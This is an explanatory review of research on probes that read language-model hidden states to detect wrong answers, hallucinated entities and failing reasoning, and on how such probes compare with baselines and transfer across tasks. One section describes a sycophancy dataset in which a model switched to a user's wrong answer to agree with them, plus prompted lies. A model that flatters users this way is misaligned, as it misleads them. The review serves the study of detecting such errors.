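Orgad and colleagues used probes trained on correctness data to measure how much harder confident errors are to detect. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. For Mistral's chat version, a probe reached an AUROC of 0.84 at identifying questions that produced more than ten different answers, but only 0.67 for questions where the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Varied answers are evidently easier to detect from hidden states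 than a repeated wrong answer.

Orgad and colleagues also let their best probe choose among the 30 answers. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, such as those where a right and a wrong answer came up about equally often. They conclude that a model can encode the right answer and still produce a wrong one. Some of the categories consist of questions the model usually gets wrong, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. The probe had also learned from thousands of marked answers how to recognize a correct answer in the hidden states, so the higher accuracy is the result of the model and the probe together.

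*No Answer Needed* revisited the question behind P(IK) with frozen open-weight models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used only the hidden state at the last token of the question, in six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. On trivia, this gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83, compared with 0.50 to 0.64 for the confidence that the models stated as a percentage. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, the two scores were 0.80 and 0.57. The direction found on trivia also worked for birth years and city locations, but it was close to chance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

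The scores for individual questions look like measures of confidence. Among questions about birth years, Mistral's highest-scoring correct answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring errors put A. A. Milne's birth ten years late. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" clustered at the bottom of the scale, below those it attempted and got wrong, even though the probe's training labels marked both groups as wrong without distinguishing between them.

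### Invented names and dates in long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of facts, some right and some invented, so a single score for the whole answer is of little use. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes probes trained to score every token as the model writes it. The probes target entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text and can be looked up.

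Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, found the entities in each answer and marked them as supported or not. Each token then took the label of its entity. These labels are crude, because perhaps only the last digits of "born in 2002" are wrong. Training therefore moved gradually from scoring every token to scoring only the highest-rated token in each entity. The probe then needed to give only one token of an invented date a high score, but still had to give every token of a real date a low score. An entity's score at test time was also the highest score of any of its tokens.

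Obeso and colleagues tested a linear probe and a stronger version that also trains adapters, which are small sets of extra weights inside the model. They compared both with entropy, semantic entropy and perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own tokens. The table gives AUROC for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers |
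|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The advantage is largest on long answers, including medical ones that were absent from training. It is less dependable on short answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia, entropy reached 0.94 and the linear probe 0.92. The adapters also change the model's hidden states and can change what it writes, so a result obtained with them no longer describes the original model exactly.

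An AUROC of 0.87 still leaves many errors. At a threshold that falsely flagged 10% of real entities, the linear probe caught 65% of invented ones. If 200 of 1,000 entities are invented, it will flag 130 invented entities and 80 real ones, and miss 70 invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score crossed a threshold and replacing the answer with "I don't know". This made Llama 3.3 70B more accurate on the hard factual questions it still answered, but achieving a meaningful reduction in false answers also removed about half of the correct ones. They judged the method not yet reliable enough for deployment.

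The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50 entities. When the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of a probe's apparent mistakes will therefore be labelling mistakes, and it may sometimes succeed by reproducing Claude's habits. The method is also weak at detecting false relations between real entities, such as a real book credited to the wrong author.

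### Partway through a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of work before their final answer and reach provisional answers along the way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict whether these provisional answers were correct. The probes were accurate and well calibrated, and could predict correctness before the model had finished formulating a provisional answer. The models had been continuing after they reached the right answer, and using the probe to decide when to stop reduced the number of tokens by 24% without harming performance.

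Predicting that a chain of reasoning will fail is easier than repairing it. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models partway through mathematics problems and had them write a question about whatever was unresolved. A probe used the hidden states before and after this question to predict how often the model would go on to answer correctly. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. These scores are less impressive than they look, since a constant forecast of 0.85 would score 0.13 for a model that is right 85% of the time. When the probe predicted failure, the model answered its own question and rewrote the step, but this spoiled correct attempts as often as it rescued failing ones.

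Subhnil and colleagues tried to find the step at which an attempt fails. Qwen3 4B and 8B, in thinking mode, attempted 35,854 hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them four times. The researchers cut each chain of thought into steps of at least 400 tokens, restarted the model from about 60% of these steps, usually 8 or 16 times each, and counted how often it reached the right answer. They considered an attempt lost from the step after which this rate never again exceeded 10%. Some attempts were lost from the start because the problem was too hard for the model. In others, called near misses, the model still had a chance of success at the end. In the rest, the model had a chance until a single step ended it.

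A probe trained on whether the final answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only features of the text, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance to count only differences of at least 0.05, so the probe's lead was too small to count. The probe also failed more on some kinds of attempt than on others. For the 8B model, it gave a probability of at least 0.5 to 81% of the attempts that a single step had ruined, but to only 47% of the near misses. It was still well calibrated overall because wrong attempts were a minority of the data.

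Finding the step that ruined an attempt was harder still. These steps tend to come late, so the researchers compared their probes with a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through the chain. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the correct one 46.9% of the time, and a probe trained for this task did so 46.3% of the time. The probe did not beat the rule in any of ten runs, although an average of five probes beat it by 2.6 points under one of two training schemes. The hidden states may still contain the location, since the state recorded for the final step came from an earlier step in about half of the chains, and a handful of restarts per step can only roughly show where an attempt was lost.

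### What a score on held-out questions establishes

A probe's good score on held-out questions shows that the tested model's hidden states help to separate right answers from wrong ones on that kind of question. This correlation may be all a developer needs to flag doubtful answers in a product whose questions stay much the same. It does not show that the probe will work on other kinds of questions or in other models, or that the model itself uses the information.

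A probe's good score also doesn't show what the probe has found. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, using the success rates of restarted attempts, and it ranked near misses and ruined attempts in the opposite order from the first probe. Kossen and colleagues' probe for Llama 2 7B did very well even in the earliest layers on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, which allow few different meanings and so tend to have low entropy, so the probe could succeed by recognising the form of the question. Testing on held-out BioASQ questions can't reveal this shortcut, because they contain the same mixture of forms.

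A probe that predicts correctness may likewise have learned only which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models that shared a design but had different training data. The first model correctly answered 650 trivia questions that the second got wrong, and the second correctly answered 826 that the first got wrong. Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions that only it got right, but by just 5.5 points in one case and 6.8 in the other. P(IK) was therefore partly specific to the model, but showing this required comparing it with a second model trained on different data.

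## What a probe adds to the question, the answer and the output probabilities

A probe's accuracy is evidence that a chat model knows when it is wrong only if the hidden states add something to what the question, the answer and the output probabilities already predict. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, define this addition as

Δ = AUROC(*S* + *H*) − AUROC(*S*),

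where *S* is the information available without hidden states and *H* is the hidden states. Studies typically report how well *H* does alone, which leaves Δ unknown. A probe can score 0.95 and add nothing.

### Control tasks

The oldest control addresses a different worry, that a flexible probe may learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that use the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model, to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary the same random label wherever it appeared. Grammar doesn't predict these labels, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus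 the accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra tenth of a point on the real task could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second, possibly because words are easier to identify from the first.

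*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control is too unlike language. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but the control gives it one fixed label, so the best way to solve the control is purely to memorise each word's label.

Probes on chat models need other controls, because the shortcuts available to a probe vary between studies. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5 7B.

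Even if a control task shows that a probe is not just memorising, the probe may still be detecting how hard the question is from the hidden states. To rule this out, researchers need to compare the probe with a predictor that gets the same information about difficulty from another source.

### What the question alone predicts

Kazei compared probes with predictors that used only features of the prompt. The questions fell into three categories, on which Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, so knowing the category already helps a lot in predicting correctness. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points above the best prompt-based predictor's across all questions, but 2.5 points below it on obscure facts. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test folds, which was 3 to 6 points. Kazei argues that this is unsurprising because correctness depends on how an answer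 relates to the world, which the model need not represent, whereas the model itself determines whether it refuses, so its late hidden states must contain that decision.

Difficulty also explains much of a more striking result from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026). Kirin tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. A probe used the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin kept only attempts that had not stated an answer by then. The probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the same 48 tokens.

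Kirin then wrote down the analysis in advance and repeated the test on 1,164 new questions, all among the harder ones. This time the baseline also used six facts about each question, including the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these together | 0.734 |

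The hidden states appear to add 0.153 over a baseline of token probabilities alone. When the baseline also includes the six question facts, most of this apparent gain disappears, leaving 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109). This baseline is demanding because one of the six facts is which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for the baseline, so it had found something besides difficulty. Kirin's follow-up checks suggest that it was detecting how soon the model reached an answer. The model reached its wrong answer sooner in most pairs, and the probe picked the right answer in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. This difference is also visible in the text, as a simple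 classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens chose correctly 75% of the time.

The within-question result has not been replicated elsewhere so far. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and in 57% on a sister version of the model. Both intervals include 50%. Another way to account for difficulty is to use a different model's hidden states as the baseline.

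### What the answer's surface predicts

When a model writes freely, its answer may show that something went wrong. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write the conclusions of logical arguments and used two leading language models to judge them. They compared probes on the hidden states with a predictor that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features reached an AUROC of 0.947 under strict marking and 0.970 under lenient marking, while the probe reached 0.818 and 0.837. Adding the hidden states to the ten features didn't help. The models usually failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a reader could often spot a wrong answer without knowing any logic.

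The probe had looked better when Villuri and colleagues marked answers by the keywords they shared with the reference. It scored 0.856, and the surface features scored 0.870. But a keyword score depends partly on an answer's length and wording, so hidden states that reflect these will predict the score whether or not they reflect correctness. This false signal persisted even in tests on new kinds of problem. Keyword matching had accepted 15.7% of the answers as correct, while the judges accepted only 5.5% under the strict standard.

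Li and colleagues built a stronger baseline from five kinds of information: the answer chosen, its surface form, its text, the prompt, and the output scores together with agreement between samples. They fitted a predictor to each kind and combined the predictions, then added a prediction from the hidden states. In one task, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had to give the catalogue identifier for a described cyberattack technique or software weakness. An answer counted as wrong if it contained an identifier that did not exist. Adding the hidden-state prediction raised AUROC by 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama.

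There was almost no room for a larger gain, because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen. The same identifiers could appear in both training and test data, so a predictor could learn which ones were invented. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, where the answer was a letter, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060, with the larger gain for Llama. That gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included both the text of the chosen option and the model's full response, but its 95% interval, 0.026 to 0.052, still excluded zero. Hidden states alone predicted errors better on the identifier task than on the multiple-choice questions, although they added less to the baseline there.

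Villuri and colleagues conclude that free-form answers can't be used to test whether a model contains information beyond what it writes, because the answers contain too many clues. A researcher can remove these clues by restricting the answer to one word and making each of the two possible answers correct equally often.

### A model that always answers YES

A model computes output probabilities even for a one-word answer, and these probably account for much of what probes find. Carmichael (2026) reports in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* that controlling for output confidence removed 60.3% of the probe signal on average across 14 models. Villuri and colleagues tested the same idea in a setting where they could trace the information from the hidden states to the answer.

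One study used 30 logical structures, each written out on 20 topics, for a total of 600 sets of premises. It paired each set once with the true conclusion and once with a false one that differed by a single edit, such as an added "not" or two swapped names. The chat version of Qwen3-0.6B had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. It answered YES in all 1,200 trials, so it was right exactly half the time. It also answered YES to another 503 false conclusions generated by fixed rules.

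Villuri and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden states, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. They trained it on 29 structures, tested it on the 30th, and repeated this until every structure had been the test case. They chose the layer using only the training structures.

Before calling this hidden knowledge, they checked the margin between the model's scores for YES and NO, which needs no training and had an AUROC of 0.887. The model scored YES above NO every time, but generally by a wider margin for valid conclusions than for invalid ones. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, the point at which the answer switches to NO.

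Villuri and colleagues corrected the margins by subtracting the same number from each. They fitted this number on 29 structures, where it was about 2.93, and applied it to the 30th. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

An accuracy of 81% is about what the ranking allows. Villuri and colleagues report that the average margins for valid and invalid conclusions are 1.72 standard deviations apart. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, then

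AUROC = Φ(1.72 / √2) ≈ 0.89 and best accuracy = Φ(1.72 / 2) ≈ 0.81.

Subtracting a constant moves both curves without changing their overlap, so it can't improve accuracy beyond this point.

Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted number. They moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, but changed the order of the margins much less. Accuracy rose to 90.2% when the model reasoned at length before answering, so the reasoning probably did more than move the threshold.

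The offset also explains why small changes to a prompt can affect accuracy so much. Across 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. For the same reason, a correction fitted to one phrasing worked well only on phrasings with a similar offset.

Larger models left the probe much less to add.

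| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the answer margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's lead, before rounding | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. If a probe study had compared hidden states only with those written answers, this formatting failure would have looked like concealed knowledge.

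The remaining lead is small but not zero. Of the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, the probe got 63.4% right.

Part of what the probe detected was plausibility rather than logic, because many false conclusions sounded less plausible than true ones. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that nothing in the prompt could show whether the conclusion followed, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 on the full prompt. The clearest evidence that the model used the premises comes from false conclusions that swap the roles of two things and so use the same words as the true ones. On these, the probe scored 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

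### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues turn the comparison into a diagnosis for models whose answers are no better than guessing.

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the answer margin | AUROC of the probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new threshold |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | access to hidden states |
| Absent | low | about as low | neither |

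Qwen3-0.6B's problem on the logic task is mainly miscalibration. To check whether the test could also give a negative result, the model was given a list of moves on a grid and asked whether an ant would finish at a stated position. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone gave no clue to the answer. The model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was little to recover from either.

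On the easier grid task, with only two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a smaller version of the logic result, but it looks closer to concealment, because the probe's lead of 0.118 is larger than any in the logic task and the margin is barely better than a guess. Their conclusion that only a little knowledge stays out of the output therefore fits the logic task better than this one.

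The diagnosis also misses one kind of failure. When the 4B model had to answer B if the conclusion followed and A if it didn't, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one of the two option orders. The margin ranked the items almost perfectly but backwards, as if the model had attached the letters to the wrong meanings. Reversing the answers would correct this, but no change of threshold would.

The bias towards YES was present before chat training. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B answered YES nearly every time, with an average margin 2.6 standard deviations above zero, although the margin had an AUROC of 0.91. The 4B base model's margin was well centred, and the model was 91.4% accurate. The base and chat versions received different prompts, so it is unclear whether post-training made the small model's bias worse. When the small chat model was given the base model's prompt, its margin's AUROC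 fell to 0.60.

All these tasks are synthetic and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. Villuri and colleagues didn't intervene on the hidden states, so the results don't show which information in those states the model uses.

### Facts a model can rank but not produce

The strongest evidence for hidden knowledge comes from factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked models roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it had not come up. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by pairing right and wrong answers to the question and taking the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

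The share of answer pairs ranked correctly depends on how a researcher scores the answers. Gekhman and colleagues used three scores based on the model's output: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They compared these with a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and a proposed answer. The probe beat all three output scores for every model and type of question. Its average relative lead over the best output score was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B, or about 40% overall. A 40% lead would mean, for example, that the probe ranked 84% of pairs correctly if the best output score ranked 60% correctly.

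One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus with a name like a BMW engine's. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. P(True) was higher for "Volvo Buses" than for "BMW", but the same as for "BMW Group". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones, although "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it.

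A badly placed threshold can't explain these results, because accepting every proposed answer too readily raises P(True) for all of them without changing their order. So the YES bias in the logic task doesn't explain the finding, and the two studies do seem to disagree about how much information is missing from the output.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in units. In relative terms, the probe's lead in the logic task was about 9% for Qwen3-0.6B, not far below the 14% for Llama. The lead was under 1% for the 8B model, but a smaller experiment by Gekhman and colleagues found a 12.5% lead for Qwen3 32B, so scale alone evidently doesn't close the gap for facts.

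The tasks also differ. In the logic task, the prompt contains everything needed for the answer, and the margin and the probe both measure whether the conclusion follows. The probability of generating an answer is a less direct measure because it also depends on wording and on how common a name is. P(True) is the closest equivalent to the YES-NO margin. It was the best output score throughout and is the reason Llama's gap was so small.

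The probe also had the advantage of training on answers marked right or wrong, while the output scores received no training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the people and things in the training questions out of the test, so the probe couldn't rely on memorised facts. It could still have learned what right answers tend to look like, such as how specific they are.

One experiment could settle much of this by training a predictor on the text of the answers, their probabilities and P(True), then measuring how much adding hidden states improves its ranking of answers to the same question. A large improvement would support Gekhman and colleagues, while one of about 0.01 would suggest that the logic result extends to facts. The practical benefit is modest so far. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for choosing the most probable answer.

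*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) also shows how much results depend on the output baseline. The first version reported that the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers, computed from just 50 examples, was much better at picking the right option than the model's output. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, using this direction raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy from 44.4% to 66.5%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the gains across models were 38 to 52 percentage points. But the output baseline was the probability of each option's text, which varies with phrasing as well as truth. A fairer test would show the model all the options and compare its scores for their letters. The paper's current title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, reverses the first version's message.

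### Recall and truth

A probe that adds something to every baseline may still have found only a property that usually accompanies truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject of the question. A model that knows little about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with an arbitrary city. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may answer Chicago because it has learned a strong link between Obama and that city. Both answers are wrong, but the model reaches the second much as it would reach a correct one.

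Cheang and colleagues separated these errors by blocking attention from the words naming the subject and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors on 12,293 questions. They then tested how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The last row uses only the monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page.

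| AUROC | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Answer probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

For unassociated errors, page views alone come within 0.06 to 0.08 of the probe. The probe is much less accurate on associated errors, but the hidden states add more there because the other two signals are no better than guessing. This is some evidence that the hidden states contain more than a record of recall, though the extra information is too little to make a reliable detector. The cut-off between the two kinds of error is somewhat arbitrary, and all the questions asked for short completions.

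A probe's overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions. Associated errors were about 1% of Llama's mistakes on the least popular subjects and nearly 30% on the most popular. A probe will score better on a test of obscure names than on questions about the well-known people and places that users may ask about more often.

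## Whether a probe trained on one task works on another

A probe's AUROC can vary with the mix of questions within a dataset, and it can vary much more between datasets. To measure the second effect, a researcher trains a probe on one dataset, freezes its weights, and applies it to hidden states from another dataset at the same layer and token position. If the AUROC stays similar, the probe is probably detecting something the two tasks share.

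### What to compare a transfer score with

Researchers usually treat the score of a probe trained on the target dataset as the ceiling for transfer. A transfer AUROC of 0.65 is poor if that probe reaches 0.95 and quite good if it reaches 0.68. A score well below 0.5 means the transferred probe separates true from false but ranks them backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found such a reversal in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on the first kind but had an AUROC near 0 on the second. These probes may have learned whether the city and the country match, since a match makes a plain statement true and a negated one false. From the middle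 layers on, probes trained on the same data handled both kinds, so a study of a single layer could have reported either result.

Transfer can also succeed because the two datasets use similar words. To check this, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains a classifier on the wording alone and tests it across datasets in the same way as the probe. When trained on plain and negated statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish translations, the wording classifier was right 50% of the time. Published truth probes for two Llama 2 models had reached 96% and 99%, so shared wording can't explain their success.

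### Nearly orthogonal directions

Probes transfer less well between question-answering tasks. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini) on seven datasets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions (NQ), SimpleQA and SQuAD cover general knowledge, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K cover arithmetic. Probes transferred fairly well between TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, but less well between those three and the biology and arithmetic datasets.

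Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, *w*₁ · *w*₂ / (|*w*₁| |*w*₂|), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For Qwen, most pairs were below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and NQ pair was above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59. The researchers also forced most of each probe's weights to zero, which did not hurt its accuracy. Most pairs of these sparse probes shared less than 15% of the coordinates they used.

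"Orthogonal" is a strong word for this. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and even 0.3 would be a good deal of overlap, since two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Azizian and colleagues measured the poor transfer directly, though, so that finding doesn't depend on the word.

Even a probe trained on six datasets did clearly worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. The best weighted sum of the six datasets' separate directions also did worse, although the researchers used labelled answers from the seventh to choose the weights. When they added the seventh dataset to the training mixture, a single probe did almost as well as the specialised ones.

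Transfer matters to anyone who needs a guaranteed error rate on new tasks. Azizian and colleagues wanted probes to accept at most 30% of wrong answers. With ordinary thresholds, the probes accepted 34% on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried lowered the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report a similar pattern in 11 models. Probes trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on others, while probes trained jointly on several datasets scored between 0.73 and 0.91 for chat models with at least a billion parameters.

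### From artificial sentences to a model's own answers

Many of the best transfer results come from template sentences filled with randomly chosen false values. These can be absurd, as in Azaria and Mitchell's example of a sentence that gives hydrogen an atomic number of 34. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results almost exactly in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (ACL 2025), then made the sentences harder.

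They used each model to rank every possible value for a template by likelihood and kept only facts whose true value was in the top tenth. For the false version, they picked a value about as likely as the true one. They also built a more realistic test from the models' own answers to TriviaQA questions. They sampled ten answers per question, used GPT-4o mini to mark them, and kept questions for which about half the answers were right. The table gives accuracy at the layer that worked best on the original sentences. Guessing would give 50%.

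| Test sentences | Llama 2 7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random false values | 83% | 71% |
| Plausible false values | 74% | 65% |
| The model's own trivia answers | 59% | 58% |

The first two rows use probes trained on the original sentences, so the drop between them is a failure to transfer. The last row is more discouraging, because Servedio and colleagues trained those probes on the same kind of answers they tested, holding out one quiz website at a time, and the probes still performed poorly. The choice of questions may be part of the reason, since half the answers to every question are right and a probe that relies on question difficulty therefore does no better than chance. The probes also used the last token, and they might have done better at the exact-answer position that helped Orgad and colleagues.

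Transfer can also fail on artificial sentences if they require more steps. Poulis and colleagues tested statements about, for example, whether exactly two cities in a list are in Germany. Probes trained on simple facts still worked when the list had two cities, since a model can check both, but failed when it had five. Even a probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on five-city lists, against 0.82 for one trained on five-city lists. But probes trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" reached 0.96 on statements about cities. The number of steps seems to have mattered more than the subject, although the harder statements were also longer.

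The prompt also mattered. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to those found without it. With such instructions, however, probes trained on one-step sums perfectly separated true city statements from false ones.

### Five types of truth and two types of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why some studies find a general truth direction and others find only local ones. It proposes that a model has both, along with directions that work for some kinds of truth and not others. The main model studied is the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B.

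Their first datasets cover five types of truth:

- definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in Tolkien's novel
- ethical, where the model judges whether a described action is wrong

For the first four types, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then false versions of them, and the researchers removed poor ones by hand, leaving about 1,200 statements per type. The ethical set has 4,000 examples from an existing benchmark. In the chat template, the user asks for a fact and the claim is the assistant's reply. The probe's input is the hidden state averaged over the reply.

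The sycophancy dataset consists of replies the model wrote itself. Ying and colleagues asked multiple-choice science questions to find the model's own answer, such as A. They asked again with a short biography of an expert user who believed the answer was D, and kept the cases where the model switched to D. They paired each of these lies with an honest reply, in which the same expert believes A and the model answers A. The model agrees with the user in both, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. The model switched to the user's answer on only 8.5% of questions.

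The last dataset separates truth from what the user expects. Its prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues count a true statement as a lie, because it breaks the user's expectation, and a false statement as honest. This use of "lie" is debatable, but the dataset does test whether a probe tracks the facts or what the user expects.

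Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes for the five types also worked well on one another, scoring 0.99 from definitional to empirical truth, for instance, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lie. That is surprising for the inverted statements, because a probe that still tracked literal truth would rank them backwards and score near 0. These probes apparently tracked neither the facts nor the expectation. A probe trained on the inverted statements scored about 0.28 on the five types, so it had partly learned literal truth with the sign reversed.

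A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that probes transferred better between sycophancy and the other types in base models than in chat models. The reported transfer among the five types may be slightly overstated, because they chose the layer and the probe design to maximise it.

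### A cosine weighted by the data

Ordinary cosine similarity predicted these results poorly. It was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues replaced it with

cos_Σ(*w*₁, *w*₂) = *w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₂ / √(*w*₁ᵀΣ*w*₁ · *w*₂ᵀΣ*w*₂),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. It records how much the states vary along each coordinate and how coordinates vary together. The literature calls this Mahalanobis cosine similarity. If all coordinates varied equally and independently, it would equal the ordinary cosine.

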